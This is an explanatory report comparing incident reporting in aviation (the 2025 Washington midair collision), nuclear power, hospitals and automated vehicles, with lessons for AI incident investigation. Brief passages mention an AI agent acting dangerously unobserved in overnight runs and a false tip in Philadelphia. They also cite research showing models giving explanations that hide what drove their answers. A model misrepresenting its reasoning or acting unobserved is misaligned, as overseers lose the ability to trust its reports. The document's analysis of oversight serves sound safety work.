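The NTSB is too small to have an expert on every aircraft and procedure, so under its *party system* it invites organisations with technical knowledge, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the unions, to send specialists. They work in groups under NTSB investigators to establish the facts. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026) reports that the Washington investigation had 13 groups, on subjects including aircraft systems, air traffic control and human performance. The parties know the most about the accident but often have the most to lose from the findings, so the NTSB keeps lawyers and insurers out of the groups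 and writes the analysis itself.

Federal law forbids the NTSB to release audio from a cockpit voice recorder, though it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. People suing for damages also cannot use the Board's report as evidence. Pilots accept being recorded throughout their working day partly because of these limits.

Annex 13 calls for a preliminary, mainly factual report within 30 days. It recommends a final report within twelve months where possible (Wood, 2026, *NTSB Final Report*). Investigators can make urgent recommendations before then, but regulators decide whether to ground an aircraft, and the Boeing 737 MAX kept flying after its first fatal crash.

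The recipients of a recommendation can refuse it. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to make air-tour operators in busy areas carry equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts and warns the pilot. In November 2024, the FAA replied that its current requirements were adequate. Two months later, an airliner without that equipment collided with a helicopter in Washington. The proposed rule for tour operators would not have covered the airliner. But an NTSB simulation found that the equipment could have given the airliner's crew their first alert 59 seconds before the collision, instead of the warning they received about 20 seconds before.

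### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter flying south along the Potomac River hit a PSA Airlines jet that was about to land. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was using Route 4, which passed beneath the approach to one of the airport's runways. Even a helicopter that stayed at the 200-foot limit and followed the east bank of the river would pass only about 75 feet below a landing jet. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

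Controllers relied on *visual separation*, in which a pilot says he can see the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's instructor pilot did this twice in the last two minutes before the collision, but the NTSB concluded that his crew never knew a collision was coming.

Aviation had plenty of data on this hazard. The table gives the NTSB final report's main counts of close encounters between aircraft and helicopters near the airport.

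| Record | Who held it | Encounters near the airport | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports | Airlines and ASIAS | 85 (2020–24) | 1.5 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA and ASIAS | 90 (2013–24) | 0.7 |
| ASRS reports | NASA, open to the public | 33 (1988–2024) | Under 0.1 |
| Army near-miss reports | Army | None (2019–25) | 0 |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | FAA and ASIAS | 15,214 (2021–24) | 390 |
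| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | FAA and ASIAS | 85 (2021–24) | 2.2 |

The 15,214 encounters are less alarming than they first appear. They amount to 1.6% of airline flights in and out of the airport, and radar doesn't show whether the pilots could see each other and were keeping clear as the rules allowed. The 85 closest encounters are much harder to dismiss.

Another statistic misleadingly made Reagan National look safer than average. Collision-avoidance systems told pilots to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near the airport, against a national average of 21.7. But to avoid false alarms near the ground, the systems do not give those instructions to a descending aircraft below 900 feet. The rate therefore did not cover the last part of the approach, where the collision happened.

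*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chairwoman's testimony to Congress, explains why so much data led to little action. The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to most of the data. Between June 2022 and May 2025, its software flagged 874 encounters around the airport for review, but its reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They were mainly checking whether anyone had broken a rule, and under visual separation two aircraft can pass very close to each other without anyone breaking one.

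The Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from its helicopters. Defence policy required one, but nobody had funded it. The Army also took no part in ASIAS. A later analysis of radar data found that 260 of 523 helicopter flights along the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened had exceeded the altitude limit at some point.

Many helicopter pilots didn't know they had been in a near miss. If a helicopter without a collision-avoidance system sets off the one in an airliner, only the airliner's crew gets the warning. The FAA had no established process for telling the helicopter's crew or operator, and the helicopter can be hard to identify months later. When one operator found out that its helicopters were triggering these warnings, it changed its procedures. The NTSB now wants the FAA to notify everyone involved while the data still exist.

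After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of the tower's controllers proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. Members recalled that senior managers gave them no explanation of why this did not happen. The group also proposed marking "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused, saying that hotspots are for movements on the ground. The FAA was supposed to review the helicopter routes every year, but it could produce no record of having done so.

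Controllers told investigators they felt comfortable using their confidential reporting programme, and they had filed 520 reports about the airport in under 13 years. Confidentiality protects people who report, but it can't make managers act on the reports, for example by redrawing a route. Just culture was weaker higher in the organisation. Some staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one safety specialist refused to talk to investigators until her retirement was final. She described harassment for objecting to unsafe practices, and said that some mandatory reports were never filed.

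The controllers had identified the place, the route and the type of collision years before the crash. Hindsight does make any warning look clearer than it was, and the FAA has many airports and many worried controllers, but that defence would be stronger if investigators had found the hazard in the radar data only after the crash.

The investigation itself worked well. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations 41 days after the collision, and the FAA removed the dangerous part of Route 4 from its charts three days later. The Board approved its findings on 27 January 2026, just inside the twelve-month target, even though the FAA had repeatedly failed to provide information investigators had requested. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations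 After Fatal D.C. Collision* reproduces the probable cause, which begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. The probable cause also includes the FAA's failure to review its routes and data or act on recommendations, and an overreliance on visual separation.

### How much of this would work for AI?

Shrishak (2023) proposed a voluntary reporting system for AI like the FAA's. Raji and colleagues (2022) would instead let citizens file reports that could lead to a regulator's audit. Wei and Heim, who cite both, suggest that AI may need two separate systems, one for learning and one for accountability. Their comparison of AI to farm pesticides is also a reason to doubt that aviation should be the main model. Pesticides can harm people far from the field, and doctors, poison centres, laboratories and government agencies each see a different part of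 the problem.

A more basic difficulty with copying ASRS is that it relies on someone noticing the near miss. A pilot who almost hits a mountain usually knows it and has a personal stake in it. But when an AI agent does something dangerous in one of several thousand overnight runs, nobody may be watching. In Philadelphia, neither the developer nor the police noticed anything for 72 days. Flight-data monitoring is therefore a better model for AI developers, because it starts from the recordings and doesn't need a witness.

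Voluntary reports would still be useful for things that logs don't record, such as a manager brushing off a warning about a test. Sending them to an organization outside the regulator makes as much sense for AI as it did for aviation in 1976. Removing names protects a pilot because thousands of others could have written the same report. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a description of an unusual incident could identify the company, and perhaps the team, however carefully an analyst edited it.

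AI development would also need a different kind of immunity. The FAA's offer to waive suspensions appeals to pilots because they have a licence to lose. AI researchers don't need a licence, so the same offer wouldn't help them. They would want protection against being fired or sued by their employer. A company might want immunity from fines, but that is a much bigger concession than forgiving one pilot's mistake, and it appeals only to companies that expect to be fined.

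Recordings are easier to obtain in AI than in aviation, because a developer can store the full transcript of every run and nobody has to recover it from a crash site. But the evidence may be split among several organizations. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that an agent's capability lies in its scaffolding as much as in its model, and that the company that trains a model is often not the one that runs it. Aviation's party system was built for this kind of problem. Several people have proposed creating an investigator for AI incidents, which could bring the developer, the company running the agent and the owner of the affected website into the same groups, and still write the analysis alone.

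A more serious objection is that AI systems change faster than aircraft. An airliner type flies for decades, so a finding about it is still useful long after a year-long investigation. An AI developer may have replaced a model within that year, or changed its scaffolding the week after the incident. But most of the NTSB's findings in Washington concerned a route, a review process and how managers handled warnings, all of which had lasted for years. An AI developer's test procedures and approval habits can also outlast several models. Findings about a particular model's behaviour do go out of date quickly, and for those the urgent recommendation, issued after 41 days, is a better guide than the twelve-month report.

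Finally, an AI system may give a false account of why it acted. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which models were given example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. People's accounts of their own actions can also be wrong. The instructor pilot over the Potomac reported seeing the jet, and NTSB investigators checked his report against the flight data, the radar and the view from the cockpit. Investigators of an AI incident can similarly check a model's chain of thought against its commands and network traffic, provided that the developer kept these records and the agent could not alter them.

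## When do reports lead to repairs in nuclear power and medicine?

Between the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 and the accident at Three Mile Island, people in nuclear power neglected a warning, much as aviation managers in Washington had. After the accident, the industry created an organisation to make plants act on one another's near misses. Medicine has collected far more reports than nuclear power, but they have led to much less improvement.

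### A warning that never reached the operators

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant lost the flow of water that carries heat away from its reactor. The coolant around the core heated up and expanded. A relief valve opened to let off the pressure, then stuck open, so coolant kept escaping. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty that day, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

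The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system. Steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into it. Their training had taught them not to let the tank overfill, so they shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. They took about twenty minutes to realise that the valve was open and to close a backup valve. The reactor was at only 9% of full power, and the core was undamaged.

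Two engineers at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, saw that the same mistake could end badly at full power. In November 1977, Joseph Kelly suggested that the company tell its customers when to leave the emergency pumps running. Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling, made the case again in February 1978. He proposed a rule that operators keep the pumps on until a larger injection system had spent ten minutes supplying more water than the pumps could, or until pressure and temperature were back to normal. He called the matter very serious and asked for prompt correction.

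The proposal went to the department that dealt with customers. A manager there worried that the rule could overfill the cooling system, and in August he passed the question to another department. The question was reasonable, and an engineer could probably have settled it in a few days, but nobody did. By March 1979 the company had still not sent out the rule.

The NRC handled warnings no better. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, pursued concerns about Davis-Besse for more than a year before he got a meeting with two of the agency's commissioners, six days before the accident. The agency also tended to put off problems shared by several plants by labelling them "generic", which allowed it to finish licensing a plant without resolving them, according to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979).

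The reactor at Three Mile Island was at 97% power when it lost its feedwater on 28 March 1979. The relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators cut back the emergency pumps for the same reason as at Davis-Besse. Coolant escaped for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

That summer, newspapers claimed that the manufacturer's analyses could have prevented the accident or made it much milder if they had reached operators in time. NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* examines this claim. Nobody can prove it, because operators under stress don't always follow a new instruction, but Dunn's rule addressed the same mistake that uncovered the core.

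### Utilities that inspect each other

The Kemeny Commission concluded that plants needed to do more than meet the regulations. It told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" (quoted by GAO, the congressional audit office, in 1991). The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within a year of the accident.

*Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) is an interview with an INPO executive about how the organization works. INPO has a staff of 300, plus about 60 people on loan from the industry. When an event at one plant holds a lesson for others, INPO writes a report with recommendations for them to act on. It also inspects plants. When inspectors find a serious gap, they record it and its causes as an "area for improvement", then work with the plant to make sure its actions will close the gap.

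Each American plant gets a full evaluation every two years, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The contacts people make through the system also matter. An operator at Entergy's River Bend plant asked for help from a manager he had met on a committee. The manager worked for a competitor, Exelon, but he spent a week at River Bend with his superiors' support.

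INPO can't fine anyone or close a plant. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes an unusual arrangement in which the utilities oversee INPO but have also given it authority to press them for changes. Much of that pressure falls on chief executives. According to Claims Journal (2010), they have to attend a meeting about the plant evaluations, where the criticism is harsh but private. The chairman of one utility told the outlet that he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear reactors but knew less about his coal plants.

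Plants also have a financial reason to comply. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, all reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any plant. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Camacho (2026) makes a milder claim in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that insurers use INPO's standards as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

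Still, peer pressure has sometimes worked only after the regulator acted. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a history of INPO, describes how this happened at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's two top executives left.

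### Did it work?

The NRC's chair told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and credited it with today's level of safety. A 1998 MIT study cited by Camacho modelled INPO's effect and found that INPO led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is evidence about reliability more than safety, but the two overlap, since the accident at Three Mile Island began with an unexpected shutdown. INPO aims to halve "consequential events", its term for precursors to more serious events, between 2020 and 2030. Its executive told Gallier that the industry has beaten the target every year, though INPO defines and counts these events itself.

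Outsiders can check little of this because the evaluations are private. Even in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO wrote the section on what the industry does for safety.

American reactors have had no severe core damage since 1979, but that record is weaker evidence than it looks. They have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years in that time. At the rate Sattison estimated for the 1970s, there would have been about ten cases, so something clearly improved. But at his much lower rate for 1980 and 1981, there would be about a 49% chance of no cases even without further improvement. INPO had barely started its inspections by then, and the NRC was changing its own rules at the same time.

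Davis-Besse's later record complicates the case for INPO. In June 1985 the plant lost all its feedwater again, after several weeks of uncorrected trouble with the main pumps. In 2001 the NRC drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year, so that inspectors could look for cracks in nozzles on top of the reactor vessel. Every similar American plant had already found such cracks, according to the campaign group NIRS. The owner objected, the NRC shelved the order, and the plant ran until February 2002. Inspectors then found the cracks, along with a hole that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the vessel's lid. Only a thin inner lining had held back the coolant. By 2001 the industry was sharing information well, but the owner chose to wait even though it knew about the cracks elsewhere.

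INPO probably made the industry safer, mostly by making a plant's executives face consequences for ignoring a known problem. The public evidence isn't enough to tell how much safer.

### Millions of reports from hospitals

Healthcare reformers wanted a system like aviation's, which they symbolized with the "orange wire". If a mechanic finds a defective orange wire in one aircraft, every airline that flies that type of aircraft soon checks its own. Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argues that hospitals copied the reporting but left out most of the investigation. He compares the result to the 47 filing cabinets of old investigations that British Airways had in 1989 but lacked the staff to search for trends.

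England and Wales built a national database for reports of any unintended or unexpected incident that did or could lead to harm. Of the 1.7 million incidents in Macrae's figures, about a fifth (some 340,000) were falls. Falls can kill frail patients, but a hospital learns very little from another thousand routine reports of them. Macrae would count common falls in some other way and keep incident reporting for serious, unusual or surprising events. He notes that airline investigators worry about getting too many reports, whereas health services tend to celebrate a rising total.

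Around 2009, a doctor writing on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog estimated that staff time spent on incident reports cost $1.6 million a year at his hospital and $2.4 billion a year across the United States. He said most of this work yielded no useful insight. His national figure assumes 30 million reports and 40 million hours of work, or 80 minutes per report.

Hospital reporting systems miss most events that harm patients. Classen and colleagues (2011) reviewed the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals. They found 354 adverse events through a structured search of the records, but only four through the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital staff had reported 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. The medical defence body MDDUS cites research that puts the reporting rate in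 Britain at 5% to 30%.

A more recent report from the inspector general, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), found that hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture and made improvements after even fewer. Encouraging staff to report more events would not increase the share that hospitals investigate or act on.

Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens, in *Opportunities for incident reporting*, think Macrae gives up on the reports too easily. They agree that collecting more reports isn't a goal in itself, but their group had analysed more than 50,000 free-text reports from primary care and developed a method for extracting lessons from them. They would target particular professions or problems. In practice their position is close to Macrae's, since both want people to choose which reports deserve attention.

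Macrae hoped an independent national investigator would help, and had advised the parliamentary inquiry that proposed one. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch opened in England in 2017, a year later than planned. In 2023 it became a statutory body, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), with legal protection for what witnesses tell it. Organisations must reply to its recommendations but don't have to carry them out. HSSIB's 2024 report, *Recommendations but no action*, described a health service with more safety recommendations than it could implement or track. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash proposed moving HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. That would weaken the separation between investigator and regulator that Macrae had wanted to copy from aviation.

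### Who owns the fix, and who checks it

| | Davis-Besse warning, 1977–79 | Plants under INPO | English hospitals around 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which events get attention? | One serious event | Events with lessons for other plants | Almost anything |
| Who analyses them? | The manufacturer's specialists | INPO staff and people on loan from plants | Often a line manager |
| Who has to fix the problem? | Nobody | The plant, with its chief executive answerable to peers | Often unclear |
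| Who checks the fix? | Nobody | INPO and the NRC | Often nobody |

The first column is the most instructive because Babcock & Wilcox picked the right event and its experts understood it within months, but the warning still failed. It failed because no one person had to get the rule to customers by a certain date, and nobody noticed when it didn't arrive. A health service that improved only how it selects and analyzes reports could fail in the same way.

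Federal rules require every American nuclear plant to run a corrective action programme. For significant faults, the plant must find the cause and act to prevent a repeat. This is a stricter requirement than completing the planned work, because a manager can close an action once the work is done, whether or not it did any good. Kellogg and colleagues (2017) examined 302 investigations at an American hospital over eight years. The most common remedies were training, changes to a process, and reminders of existing policy, and the same kinds of event kept happening.

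Checks also need to be done by someone with a reason to be strict. Ten years after Three Mile Island, the NRC published the status of the Kemeny Commission's recommendations, including unfinished work. This made delays visible but didn't end them. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the watchdog group POGO, accused the agency of letting significant safety problems "fester for years".

AI developers can often check whether a fix would have prevented an error by replaying the original run with the fix in place, which hospitals can't do when they introduce a new checklist after an error in an operation.

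### Which of the two does AI resemble?

Differences between the two fields explain much of the gap between nuclear power and medicine. The United States has fewer than a hundred power reactors, most of them similar, and everyone agrees that the worst outcome is a damaged core. Hospitals treat thousands of conditions in patients who are already ill, so it is often hard to tell whether an error did the harm. But some parts of medicine are as uniform as a reactor fleet, and reporting has worked better there. Since 1996, British specialists have reviewed reports of serious reactions to blood transfusions. They linked a dangerous lung reaction to plasma from female donors, who can develop the antibodies responsible during pregnancy. From 2003, the blood services used plasma mainly from male donors, and the specialists could see from later reports that the reaction had become much rarer. The specialists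 had few events to review and the expertise to interpret them, the blood services were clearly responsible for the fix, and later reports could be used to check whether it had worked.

Inside the laboratories, AI resembles nuclear power. A few companies build the most capable models, and a flaw in a model is present in every copy, much as Dunn's warning applied to every reactor of the same design. AI resembles medicine once thousands of businesses run those models for different purposes, because information about incidents is then scattered among them. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which patients and their families helped find incidents that staff had not reported. AI users and affected outsiders could do the same. The nuclear approach is practical for near misses in training and testing, but reports from the public will need heavy filtering.

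*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system close to the nuclear approach, but run by the government. Before releasing a system, a developer would write down its argument that the system poses no threat to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. A government agency would look for root causes and could make all relevant developers fix them. This is a good rule for selecting events because it would include a harmless failure of an important safeguard but exclude trivial errors. However, the proposal covers systems already released to the public, so it would not cover the false tip in Philadelphia, which came from a developer's own test. Ortega says the same kind of argument could in principle cover internal use.

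A voluntary AI version of INPO would be harder to start. In 1979 most American utilities had regional monopolies, so they lost little by helping each other, and they had just seen how one company's accident could hurt them all. AI developers compete for the same customers. Today's nuclear start-ups may be a better guide to how AI developers would behave. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. One of the others said it was too early to commit before it knew what the NRC would require. INPO's executive told Gallier that the newcomers also want to protect their designs, so INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of them. Similar agreements could help AI laboratories exchange incident reports, but a laboratory would still need a reason to act on the reports, such as a shared insurance bill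 or a regulator able to halt its work.

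## How are near misses recorded for automated vehicles?

Automated cars record what their sensors pick up and what their software does, including on trips when a car nearly hits someone. But most of the reports that American regulators receive concern crashes. Regulators can halt a company's work, as California did to the robotaxi firm Cruise in 2023, but they have much less information than the companies do.

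### Measuring a crash that didn't happen

Traffic engineers were counting near misses at junctions long before automated vehicles existed. Their best-known measure is *time to collision*, the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. If a car is 20 metres from a stopped van and approaching at 10 metres a second, the time to collision is 2 seconds. Many studies treat anything below about 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict.

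A time to collision of 2 seconds is more dangerous at higher speeds. If the driver needs one second to react, the car in the example, travelling at 10 metres a second, has 10 metres left and must slow by 5 metres a second every second. That is hard braking, but any car can do it. At 20 metres a second with a gap of 40 metres, the time to collision is still 2 seconds, but the car has 20 metres left after the driver reacts and must brake twice as hard, which is about the limit for good tyres on a dry road. The measure also misses tailgating, because a car that follows another at the same speed isn't closing the gap.

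Engineers use *post-encroachment time* for crossing paths. It is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a car reaches a point 0.8 seconds after a cyclist has cleared it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. This measure requires no guess about what might have happened, but it doesn't show whether someone had to swerve to create that gap.

Hard braking is the easiest sign of a near miss to record, because any car with a motion sensor can log it. However, a count of hard braking doesn't distinguish stopping for a child from stopping for a shadow. It also leaves out the most dangerous failure, in which the car never reacts to the hazard.

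Companies can also replay an event in simulation. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published such an analysis in 2020, covering 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix. Whenever a test driver had taken over, engineers simulated what the car would have done if left alone. The cars had actually made contact with something 18 times, and the simulations added 29 contacts that the drivers had probably prevented. The results depend on the company's assumptions about how pedestrians and other drivers would react.

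These measures predict crashes moderately well in aggregate. Researchers at Virginia Tech put cameras and sensors in 100 ordinary cars for about a year and recorded 69 crashes and 761 near crashes. Feng Guo and colleagues found in 2010 that crashes and near crashes tended to rise together, although estimates based on near crashes understated how much a factor such as distraction adds to the risk. Ronald Knipling, a road-safety researcher, objected in 2015 that such events are mostly mild and reveal little about serious crashes. Critics of Heinrich's triangle make much the same objection.

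Most of this evidence also comes from human drivers. A computer can brake within a fraction of a second, so a gap that would frighten a person may be routine for it. It can also fail even when it has plenty of time to react.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The test driver was looking at her phone. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it did, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking to reduce false alarms, and had disabled the braking system that Volvo built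 into the car.

In its final report, in November 2019, the NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of test drivers, and failure to deal with people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had no safety division and no safety management system, which is a formal process for finding hazards, fixing them and checking the fixes.

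In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes while in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber, so the crash record mostly reflected other people's driving. Uber had better evidence internally. Cameras filmed the test drivers, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. Five days before Herzberg's death, an operations manager named Robbie Miller warned executives in an email that the cars were hitting things far too often. He also described a near miss from November 2017, when a test car drove onto a sidewalk in Pittsburgh, and said managers had essentially ignored it until he raised it.

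A count of hard-braking events would have been misleading here. The one-second pause was meant to prevent unnecessary braking, so it would have lowered the count while making the car more dangerous.

### The federal crash order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had no routine way of learning about crashes involving driving automation until it issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while a person supervises. The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash.

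NHTSA's current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car that contributes to a collision between other road users also counts as involved.

| Event | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital trip, airbag deployment, or impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
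| A tow truck removes a vehicle, with none of the above | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Other crash with more than $1,000 of damage | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Other crash with less damage, if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Near miss without contact | No report | No report |

The deadlines run from the day the company receives notice of the crash, and even an unverified news story counts as notice. A late, incomplete or false report can cost the company up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million. NHTSA publishes most of each report, but a company can ask it to keep the narrative confidential.

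The 2025 amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and significantly eased some of the duties, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Before then, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, and there was no $1,000 threshold. The order now runs until April 2028. NHTSA announced that it planned to propose a permanent version while the order was still due to expire in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. But in May 2026 it was still seeking fresh approval to collect reports under the existing order.

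The order does reveal dangerous patterns once crashes occur. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that crash reports prompted an investigation in October 2024 into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in fog, glare and other poor visibility. But the reports don't include how far each fleet drove, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

### Cruise: on time and incomplete

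On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day and played them a video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that the staff had meant officials to learn what happened from the video itself. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and the staff didn't mention the dragging. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it before the company finished briefing officials.

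California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later, in a deal with federal prosecutors, it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Cruise notified NHTSA a day after the incident, but its first report contained almost no useful information about what the car had done, which was what the agency wanted to know.

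### Tesla: when does a company have notice?

NHTSA began investigating Tesla in August 2025 because the company had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. Claims Journal reported that Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the fault.

NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), lists more than 120 reports that may have been delayed. NHTSA asked when the first Tesla employee learned of each crash and whether faulty parts had kept cars from sending data. It also asked about crashes that customers had reported to Tesla but Tesla had not passed on. Tesla's answers were due on 6 November 2025. NHTSA does not appear to have published an outcome.

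The question about the first employee matters because the reporting deadline starts when the company has notice of a crash. If a car sends its crash data to a company server and nobody reads it for three months, the company can argue that it had no notice until someone did. NHTSA can reply that its definition of notice covers information in any form, including reports from vehicles. Even on that reading, the order limits only the time between notice and the report. A company whose cars fail to send the data can take months to discover a crash and still report it on time.

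### California's disengagement reports

California tried to collect something closer to near misses. For about a decade, it required companies testing automated cars there to report their *disengagements* every year. These were the times when the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety.

Journalists' rankings of companies based on these reports were close to meaningless. For 2018, Waymo reported about one disengagement every 11,000 miles and Apple about one a mile. But Apple changed its definition during the year, and once it counted only the disengagements it considered important, its rate fell to about one every 2,000 miles. Companies also chose where to test, so one that drove on quiet suburban streets would rank above one that drove in central San Francisco. Because a low figure was good publicity, companies had a reason to discourage test drivers from taking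 over early, even though a cautious driver should. The reports covered only testing, so they left out cars in commercial service.

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Companies must now provide data on system failures, hard braking and *immobilisations*, in which a car gets stuck, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Police can issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" when a car breaks a traffic law. The state also requires data on miles driven and can restrict a fleet's size, speed or location, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Analysts can at least use the mileage to calculate rates. Hard braking is also more clearly defined than a disengagement, though a company can still reduce the count by making its cars slower to brake.

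### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped to let students off. According to NHTSA, the car first stopped, then turned across the front of the bus, near the students, and drove past the extended stop arm. It hit nobody, so the crash order did not require a report. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the agency opened an investigation in October because of the news coverage, and reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done this before. Austin's school district had documented 19 cases by early December. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

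Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's account. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's own monitoring caught the incident, which no police officer or camera had. In October, engineers traced the behaviour to an August software release. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses, and the release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the release, a car waiting for a stopped bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October, installed it on every affected car by 17 November, and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

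Waymo was quick to find a cause and choose a fix within 38 days, but that cause was probably not the only one. Waymo writes that the behaviour appeared only with the August release, but Atlanta's schools had been reporting cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's district counted five more in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), although the update may not have reached every car by then.

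NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a clear recurrence on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It queried a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The August software fault doesn't explain this case, because the car had stopped and the worker made the mistake. Waymo could have replayed every earlier event on the new software, found that all the cars stayed stopped, and still missed this weakness.

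The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure of the fix. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would. The January car was on the road at 7:55 a.m., so Waymo was still operating at those hours. Waymo was more cautious later in 2026, when it recalled cars that could drive into closed freeway construction zones and, according to NHTSA, restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix.

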